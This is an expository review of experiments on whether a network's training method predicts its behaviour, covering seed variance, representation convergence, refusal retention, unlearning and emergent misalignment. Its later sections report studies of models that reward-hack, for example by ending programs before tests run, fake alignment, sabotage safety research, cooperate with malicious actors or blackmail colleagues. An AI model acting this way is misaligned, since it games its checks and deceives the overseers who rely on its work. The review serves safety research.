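| Vision transformer | 0.3% | 32.7% |
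| Small residual network | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Large residual network | 0.0% | 9.6% |

These networks had nearly identical training results. On new images, networks tended to make the same mistakes as others with the same architecture, but not the same mistakes as those with a different one. Knowing a network's architecture would therefore help to predict its mistakes much more than knowing its optimiser would.

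*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses simpler linear models, which behave similarly, to argue that networks able to follow many paths still follow similar ones because the task has only a few important dimensions. Sorting photographs into ten classes has one right answer for each image, so networks might differ more on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as holding a conversation.

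### Do networks form the same internal representations?

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks can use different numbers and still represent the same inputs as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, from which a network infers what the world outside is like.

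Huh and colleagues compared two networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both representations and measuring how much the two lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

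"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks may come to represent data in similar ways as they become more capable. Each additional task rules out some representations, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer left to choose from. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to form the best one. Finally, deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. If this is right, differences between development methods could matter less as AI systems become more capable.

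*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Several common measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

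Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then counting only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled data would usually give. After this correction, measures of overall structure lost most of their trend towards convergence. Networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Chance alone produces only a low score on the nearest-neighbour measure. With 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, unrelated networks would overlap by only 1% on average.

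*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that better-performing models are more similar only under the nearest-neighbour measure. Other critics accept that some similarity exists but question what it means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations cannot converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. For example, a pattern that appears whenever a network is shown a cow might stand for cows, or for anything that looks like a cow from a distance.

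Two networks with identical representations could still behave differently, because behaviour also depends on how the rest of each network uses them. For example, two chatbots could both group requests for bomb-making instructions together, but one could refuse them while the other answers. Later training can also reduce the similarity between representations. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, matched language models less closely after fine-tuning on image classification.

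### Same score, different answers

The random seed is the smallest part of a method that a developer can change. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Hubinger cited the resulting models as evidence of path dependence. All the runs used the same pretrained model and the same data, and differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and in the random selection of examples for each training step.

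On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these networks, one that made some use of grammar and one that treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the two groups lay in separate valleys of the loss. The groups therefore did the task in different ways, but the standard test did not reveal the difference because both ways usually led to the right answer.

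D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. More test questions of the same kind would not solve it, because both groups would still score well. Developers need questions on which the possible solutions give different answers, and they can write those only if they already suspect what the network might have learned.

Variation between seeds can also be less serious than it looks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases, with 1,000 runs for each size. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. Most of this variation was due to the chance selection of test questions, and with an unlimited supply of questions the standard deviation would have been about 0.21 points. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and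 an estimated 2.08 on unlimited questions, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality between runs.

Pretraining takes longer than fine-tuning and might be more consistent. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PolyPythias* with 50 complete pretraining runs, using ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the training text.

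They concluded that pretraining is "largely stable". Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy, and learned linguistic information such as parts of speech at similar points in training. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were the exceptions. Their loss suddenly jumped and their performance dropped. Their weights had begun to develop in an unusual way long before their scores fell.

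Individual answers were much less stable than average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Finished models with different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they pick the same option only 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from questions that small models can only guess at. More accurate models would have to agree more often, since two models that are each right 95% of the time must give the same answer to at least 90% of questions.

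### Changing the optimiser

Pascanu and colleagues use the term "effective expressivity" for the set of functions that a network can learn with a given training method. To illustrate the optimiser's influence, they trained small networks on MNIST digits with Shampoo, which accounts for interactions between weights, and with optimisers that mostly do not.

Pascanu and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the digit task in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They used the same starting weights for every optimiser and repeated the comparison with ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo retained more accuracy on the earlier versions. Their representations also used fewer dimensions, which may have left more room for new tasks. In another experiment, networks learned the digits two at a time. A network trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, did well only on the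 last pair, while one trained with Shampoo still recognised some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a tested method. Still, the examples show that two networks can perform equally well on the task they were just trained on but differ in how well they still perform earlier ones.

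Researchers have since studied Muon, a newer optimiser that updates whole tables of weights together. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that stochastic gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then weaker ones in turn, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. Muon therefore reduces the error quickly, but in a toy task that combined different types of data, a simplified version of it tended to miss the structure it needed to handle new examples. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) makes a more favourable case for Muon, so it is too early to say that it generally leads to worse solutions.

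Different optimisers can also produce networks that differ internally but perform much the same on standard tests. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) measures sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises around a solution. Muon's solutions were less than half as sharp as those of Adam or stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, but they were the sharpest when the learning rate followed a schedule. Yet the average gap between training and test performance stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 for every optimiser.

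*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines models along a path through weight space from a language model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, to one trained with Muon. On familiar text, the loss rose only slightly along the path, so the two solutions were not in clearly separate valleys like the two groups of BERT models. On unfamiliar text, models partway along the path had a lower loss than a weighted average of the two ends. The original models must therefore have differed in ways that affected their performance on unfamiliar text, even though a low-loss path connected them.

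### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect the abilities that a model already has.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can in a simulator. Both methods used the same prompts for each new task. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, then tested the models on unrelated abilities.

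Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of those abilities, and the losses were greatest after training in mathematics.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. A network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives a probability of 60% to "4" and 20% each to "8" and "9". The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop "9" and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Reinforcement learning tends to make a change like this, because it strengthens correct answers that the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning might instead teach the network to answer "2", which is equally correct but much further from what it did before.

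Shenfeld and colleagues measured the size of the change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They compared the original and finished models' answers on the new task. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network, whichever method they used, and 71% in the language models.

When the supervised examples were chosen to change the network as little as possible, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

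These results support both the many-routes claim and the main reply to the original argument. Two different algorithms can lead to similar behaviour if the developer chooses the data carefully, but with ordinary data they predictably lead to different behaviour. Knowing that a developer used supervised fine-tuning is therefore more useful if you also know where the example answers came from. Someone with access to both the original and finished models could measure the change directly, and would then have less need to know the algorithm.

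### How both sets of results can be true

The experiments that found agreement mostly tested ordinary inputs, while the clearest disagreements appeared on unusual ones. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unusual, and two networks disagree on 1% of ordinary inputs but on half of the unusual ones. Their overall rate of disagreement is about 1.05%, compared with about 1% if they agreed on every unusual input. A random test of 10,000 inputs would contain only about ten unusual ones, so it could easily miss the difference.

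Training data also constrain a network's answers mainly on test inputs that resemble the training examples. Its answers to rare inputs depend more on inductive bias. Mingard and colleagues compared labels for 100 ordinary digits, whereas McCoy and colleagues chose sentences on which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The studies also measure different kinds of agreement. Mingard and colleagues found that two procedures produced each set of labels about equally often, but individual runs could still give different labels. For example, two methods could each produce bag-of-words networks half the time, even though repeated runs of either method would differ.

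Knowing how a model was trained is more useful for predicting differences between methods than differences between seeds. Differences between seeds show that small details of training matter, but an observer usually can't tell in advance what a particular seed will do. Someone who knew exactly how McCoy and colleagues trained their networks would still have to test each one to find out whether it ignored word order. Shenfeld and colleagues found a consistent difference between two methods, so an observer who knew which one was used could predict that a model has probably lost some of its old abilities.

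### The scale of the evidence

Most of these experiments used small networks and simple tasks because researchers had to repeat the training many times. Peleg and Hein's main comparison used 16 training images. The largest models in *PolyPythias* have 410 million weights and were trained on a collection of 300 billion tokens. The larger of the first Apertus models has 70 billion weights, about 170 times as many, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

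The evidence is mixed on whether larger systems would agree more. They learn from more data, which rules out more possible solutions, and the evidence for shared representations is strongest among capable models. But the larger BERT varied more between runs than the smaller one, and the only two failed runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest size. Language models also receive a much wider range of inputs than digit classifiers, so even a low rate of disagreement could affect many situations.

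Shenfeld and colleagues used models closer in size to those that people use, but they measured lost abilities, not changes in goals or honesty. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a 2024 study of repeated pretraining at a similar size, in which Madaan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model ten times with different seeds. The saved models were not public, so other researchers could not test how they behaved on unusual inputs.

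## Experiments on systems that give the same outputs but were built differently

Two networks can give the same outputs on every available test and still change differently when trained further. This matters because training rarely stops when a model first passes its tests. Developers add training stages, companies fine-tune models on their own documents, and anyone can continue training a model whose weights are public. Several research groups have taken systems with matching outputs, changed them in the same way, and checked whether their outputs still matched.

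Two networks that give the same outputs can change by different amounts when trained further. Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a = 2 and b = 3, it multiplies every input by 6, and so does a second network with a = 6 and b = 1. Now suppose both take one small step of gradient descent on the same example, whose correct answer is slightly more than 6 times the input. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the product ab changes in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 13 for the first network and 37 for the second, so the second network's outputs change nearly three times as much.

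Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed larger networks of this simple kind. They found that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with similar representations.

### The last text before fine-tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether language models that score alike after supervised fine-tuning are really interchangeable. They started from a checkpoint (a saved state of a network during training) of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. The checkpoint had already trained on about 49 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues made six copies and trained each on 500 million more, using a different kind of text for each branch:

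- generic web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- writing about how AI systems should behave
- safety text, containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning used 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation then used 60,000 pairs of answers chosen mainly to make the model more helpful. The researchers repeated this post-training with three random seeds.

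After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following. The web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average across three tests, and the safety branch refused 88.2%. Preference training then made both branches refuse less often, but not by the same amount:

| Test of harmful requests | Refusals lost by the web branch | Refusals lost by the safety branch |
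|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The web branch therefore ended at about 57% and the safety branch at about 64%. Using the earlier scores to predict which branch would end up refusing more often would have given the wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues excluded test questions that also appeared in the safety text, so memorisation does not explain the gap. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a classifier that judges the meaning of an answer agreed with this count in 97–99% of cases. Preference training changed the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, so the gap is not explained by the training having less effect on the safety branch. They also examined the networks' internal activity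 but did not find a mechanism for the gap.

### Content and order

The differently filtered web text and the mathematical text did not provide protection. Writing about how AI systems should behave had no consistent effect, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety branch's advantage probably did not come from copying the wording of refusals.

The synthetic educational text gave partial protection even though it was not about safety. Its branch's final refusal rate was not statistically distinguishable from the safety branch's, but with only three seeds, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that the subject of the text does not fully explain the protection.

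Lu and colleagues then trained two more branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch that trained on the safety text last, and by 35.9 in the one that trained on it first. A list of the training data would be the same for both, so no one could use it to predict the difference without also knowing the order.

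*Fresh in memory* (2025) gives separate evidence that the order of training leaves a trace in a network. In its experiments, a language model with about 1 billion weights was fine-tuned on several datasets in turn. The model's internal activity then indicated how recently it had learned about a given subject, even after further training on mixed data. The experiments do not show that the same kind of trace affects refusals.

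### Other kinds of training and another model

To test whether the effect was specific to preference training, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by only 6.1. With a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. The rewards depended only on arithmetic, so the drop in refusals was a side effect in both cases.

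The safety branch also kept more of its refusals when the preference data came from votes by human users. In Pythia-1B, a model from another family, the web branch's refusal rate fell 25.3 points and the safety branch's fell 10.5. The Pythia branches started with less similar refusal rates (84.3% and 79.6%), so this is weaker evidence about models that start out alike.

The effect faded when the safety text was a smaller share of training:

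| Tokens before the final window | Size of the 500-million-token window relative to earlier training | Refusals saved by using safety text instead of web text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2-point gap in the main experiment because it includes test questions that overlap with the safety text. The second figure is uncertain, since results varied by 4.5 points between seeds. Shortening the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint gave a similar pattern, with a clear effect from 50 million tokens and almost none from 5 million.

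A final window of 500 million tokens would therefore probably make little difference to a model trained on trillions. But developers can use much longer final stages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion with more instructions and specialised material. Nobody has shown whether an effect like Lu and colleagues' would appear in a much larger model with a proportionally longer final stage.

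The safety branch kept more refusals but was not better overall. It also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. A classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

The original match between the branches is also weak evidence that the models were alike. Both scored about 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give.

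Other studies have found that scores before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to scores afterwards. *No Second Run* (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from one stage of pretraining. The checkpoint that ranked sixth before supervised fine-tuning ranked first after it, while the original leader fell to third. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in how strongly large weights were penalized during pretraining. Models with a stronger penalty were slightly worse at predicting text but noticeably better at reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that robot-control models with similar success rates can perform differently after further training.

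### Networks that draw the same picture

Lu and colleagues' branches matched only on selected tests, so they may already have behaved differently on other inputs. For example, the safety branch was probably better at predicting additional safety text. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by using networks whose outputs they could examine in full.

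Each of their networks takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network at every position produces a picture that records the network's complete behaviour at that resolution. The activity of each unit inside the network can also be drawn as a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the final image.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software randomly altered the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. It sometimes added new units or connections, so the networks grew over time. The process had no target picture, and a user who started with an egg might end up with a teapot.

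One of the pictures that people bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generated it into a standard layered form that performed the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull until the two pictures looked identical.

The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later units added features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contained irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only in its final output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation "unified" and "factored", because it has a single mechanism for each feature and keeps separate features apart. They call the trained network's "fractured" and "entangled", and compare it to a messy program full of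 copied code.

### What changing a single weight reveals

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing certain weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In another evolved network, which drew an apple, changing one weight moved the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained skull network usually broke the symmetry and distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

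The two skull networks therefore have different neighbours, meaning the networks that small changes to their weights would produce. Training also makes small changes to the weights, so Kumar and colleagues expect that a network with orderly neighbours would be easier to teach something related, such as a new face. The prediction is plausible, but they did not test it by training both skull networks on another picture.

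Braun and colleagues found a similar connection in their mathematical analysis. To withstand random changes in its weights, a network had to use representations that reflected its task. It could perform well on new data or withstand noise in its inputs without such representations.

Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network was orderly in a way that individual units did not reveal. Recombining the units' activity with a standard statistical method made the patterns only slightly clearer. Changing many weights together in random directions still distorted the trained network's picture more than the evolved network's. Networks made only of ReLU units, a more common design, were similarly disordered after gradient descent.

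### Why the picture networks differed

The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two methods differed in several ways. Picbreeder used evolution, human choices and networks that grew, while the other method used gradient descent, a fixed target and a fixed architecture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning mattered. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder became symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture.

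An earlier experiment suggests that a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular pictures without human selection, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the original networks. Kumar and colleagues chose pictures that Picbreeder users had already found, so their results do not show that Picbreeder could produce an orderly network for a picture chosen in advance.

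A network's architecture also affected whether it could learn to draw the skull by gradient descent. When Kumar and colleagues trained the evolved network's original, irregular architecture from random weights, all three attempts got stuck, even though evolution had found weights that worked.

Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under other conditions. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. The first network learned to draw nearly the same butterfly as a network trained without the penalty, but its internal patterns were more regular. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions within a narrow range of depths and patterns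 of connection. These results support the many-routes claim for internal organisation as well as outputs, although each route requires particular choices by the developer.

Sheppard and colleagues also tried their method on a transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With the method, the typical network needed about one twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems. Pressure towards regular activity can therefore improve learning as well as change how a network looks inside.

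It is uncertain how far the results from the picture networks apply to large language models. Each network learned a single picture, so the network trained on the skull saw no other skulls from which to learn that skulls are usually symmetrical. A language model trains on many examples of the same regularity, and Kumar and colleagues accept that this could lead to a more unified organisation. They point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. GPT-3's failure is consistent with separate mechanisms for different objects, but GPT-4's success could come from either one general mechanism or a larger number of separate ones.

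### Suppressed abilities and missing abilities

Developers sometimes want a model to lack a certain skill or piece of knowledge. They can avoid teaching it, or teach the model everything and suppress the unwanted part later. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether these two histories still matter once the models give almost the same outputs. In one experiment they compared three small language models:

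1. The first had learned English but not Korean.
2. The second had learned both languages. The researchers then trained it to match the first model's outputs on English and Korean text, until the difference was close to zero.
3. The third started from random weights and trained on the same outputs from the first model.

When the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the second learned it much faster than the other two. The third learned at about the same rate as the model that had never known Korean. Models that had learned and then suppressed multiplication and division also relearned them quickly.

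This comparison is especially informative because the second and third models had the same architecture and learned to imitate the same outputs, but started from different weights. Only the second model's starting weights came from earlier training in Korean, and that training still affected the model after its visible effects had almost disappeared. However, the outputs did not match perfectly, and the researchers compared them only on the kinds of text used in the experiment.

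To show how developers could use this result, Lee and colleagues suppressed an unwanted ability with existing methods and distilled the resulting model into a fresh network. The new network kept most of the wanted abilities but was much slower to regain the unwanted one. However, distillation can also pass on a teacher's hidden traits. In subliminal learning, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher can acquire the teacher's traits from training data that do not appear to contain them.

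Training a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly randomising the old weights before distillation. More randomisation made the unwanted ability harder to restore but required more training to repair the rest of the model. In a test on a model with about 2 billion weights, the model also lost some general knowledge, which the researchers attributed to too little training after the randomisation.

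O'Brien and colleagues compared early and late removal of knowledge in larger models, with 6.9 billion weights. For some models, they filtered out text about potentially dangerous biology before pretraining. For others, they left the text in and suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. Both approaches greatly reduced scores on that subject and had little effect on general ability.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models whose knowledge had been suppressed later in development quickly regained it, but the filtered models' scores on the restricted subject did not rise. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much training deliberately aimed at restoring the knowledge as the suppressed models did. A company could therefore undo the suppression by accident, through training unrelated to biology.

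However, the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant information, while suppression made this much harder. Using both methods protected against more kinds of misuse, but it did not stop an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. Knowing how the developer removed the knowledge would help predict which safeguard was likely to fail.

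These results concern knowledge and skills, and they may not apply to goals or values. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up in many ways. Lu and colleagues found no consistent difference in expressed values between their branches, and the ranking of the branches on flattery depended on how they scored the answers.

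### Does this refute the claim about identical systems?

A defender of the original argument could correctly reply that all these experiments compare different end systems. The two skull networks have different weights, and so do Lu and colleagues' branches. The experiments therefore don't refute the claim about identical systems. That claim also applies to learning, since an exact copy of the safety branch would respond to the same further training just as the original does.

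The experiments show that two systems can behave the same in tests and still differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, explains that similar outputs do not imply similar internal representations. This is a problem for how people usually use the claim that different development methods can lead to the same behavior. Tests might show that two methods produce models that behave alike today, but not that the models will still behave alike after an update.

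The distinction matters less if nobody changes the model, because a system's behaviour does not include what it would do with different weights. The two skull networks would keep drawing the same picture as long as their weights stayed fixed. The experiments with further training are therefore most relevant when developers plan more training, or when customers or members of the public can fine-tune the model.

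Someone with access to the weights can also look for these differences without knowing a model's history, by training a copy and testing it again. There are too many kinds of further training to try them all, but a record of how the model was developed can help testers choose which to try first. If a developer suppressed some knowledge after pretraining, for example, testers might first check whether harmless fine-tuning brings it back. The record is less useful when nobody has studied the development method. Before Lu and colleagues ran their experiment, there was little reason to expect that synthetic educational text would help a model keep its refusals.

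## Experiments that train the same conduct under different conditions

Two developers can train their models to do the same thing, such as write faulty code, but give them different reasons for doing so. Several research groups have tested whether this changes how the finished model behaves. They kept the trained conduct nearly the same and changed the request in the prompt, the model that produced the examples, or the text the model being trained had learned from earlier.

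The results also bear on a narrower claim, that training data affect behaviour but the rest of the development method makes no difference once the data are the same. This claim gives up the original conclusion, because the data are part of the method. It would still be useful if true, since anyone with a complete copy of the training data could ignore how the developer used them.

### Insecure code with and without a stated purpose

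In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the assistant did not warn them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of misconduct had led to much broader misconduct.

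Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code written for the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment in their tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that, given the stated purpose, writing insecure code did not imply that the assistant had bad intentions.

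The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the main test's eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked these eight after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

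Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the 20% rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. They also retested the code with a stated purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. With the same note, GPT-4o models trained on this code reached only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The stated purpose therefore made a large difference, but GPT-4.1 still showed some of the misbehaviour in conversations that resembled the training examples.

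A defender of the narrower claim can correctly reply that the datasets differed, because the users' requests are part of the training data. But a summary such as "6,000 examples of insecure code" would describe both, so an observer would need the full examples to predict which model was more likely to misbehave.

### The same examples with different training settings

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences and compared its answers after training on insecure code with its answers after training on secure code. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

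GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with only one seed, although the training examples were the same.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no detectable misalignment, but it became misaligned as training continued. In five of the seven cases where an open model became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

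Early stopping does not fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because these models trained on each example only once, so a shorter run used fewer examples. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, separates them better. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its earlier value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the model's performance on the task. Examining the training data alone would not have revealed this difference.

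The model's earlier training may matter too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of previous safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better initially deteriorated more. This fits the explanation, but they acknowledge that such models might be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

### Permission to cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model can end a program before the tests run, so that no test fails. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding tasks learned such tricks and then also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

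MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with prompts that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked, but their other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. By contrast, conventional safety training after the models had learned to hack removed the misbehaviour in ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

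In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. The prompt included hints about how to cheat and, in some runs, the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, with or without that sentence.

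Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of misalignment, including whether a model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague, into a score between 0 and 1. Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those given permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. However, a replication at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested. The effect may depend on the model, the tasks or the wording.

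Permission is hard to classify as either data or method. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so changing the prompt can change all the later training data. A complete log of prompts, answers and rewards could count as the data, but the method would have produced that log.

### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues proposed that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When reinforcement learning rewards cheating, it also strengthens the tendency towards that other behaviour. Giving the model permission to cheat weakens the association, because cheating is then no longer a sign of bad character.

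In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in supervised fine-tuning. They requested the unwanted trait in a prompt during training, then removed the prompt for testing. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they stated in the training prompt that the model always spoke Spanish, the finished model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

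Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The usual measure of surprise in training is the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A Spanish answer with a probability of 1% produces a loss of 4.6. If the prompt raises that probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1, leaving much less to correct.

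The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, although the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that resembled an effective one but did not mention faulty code gave no protection, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

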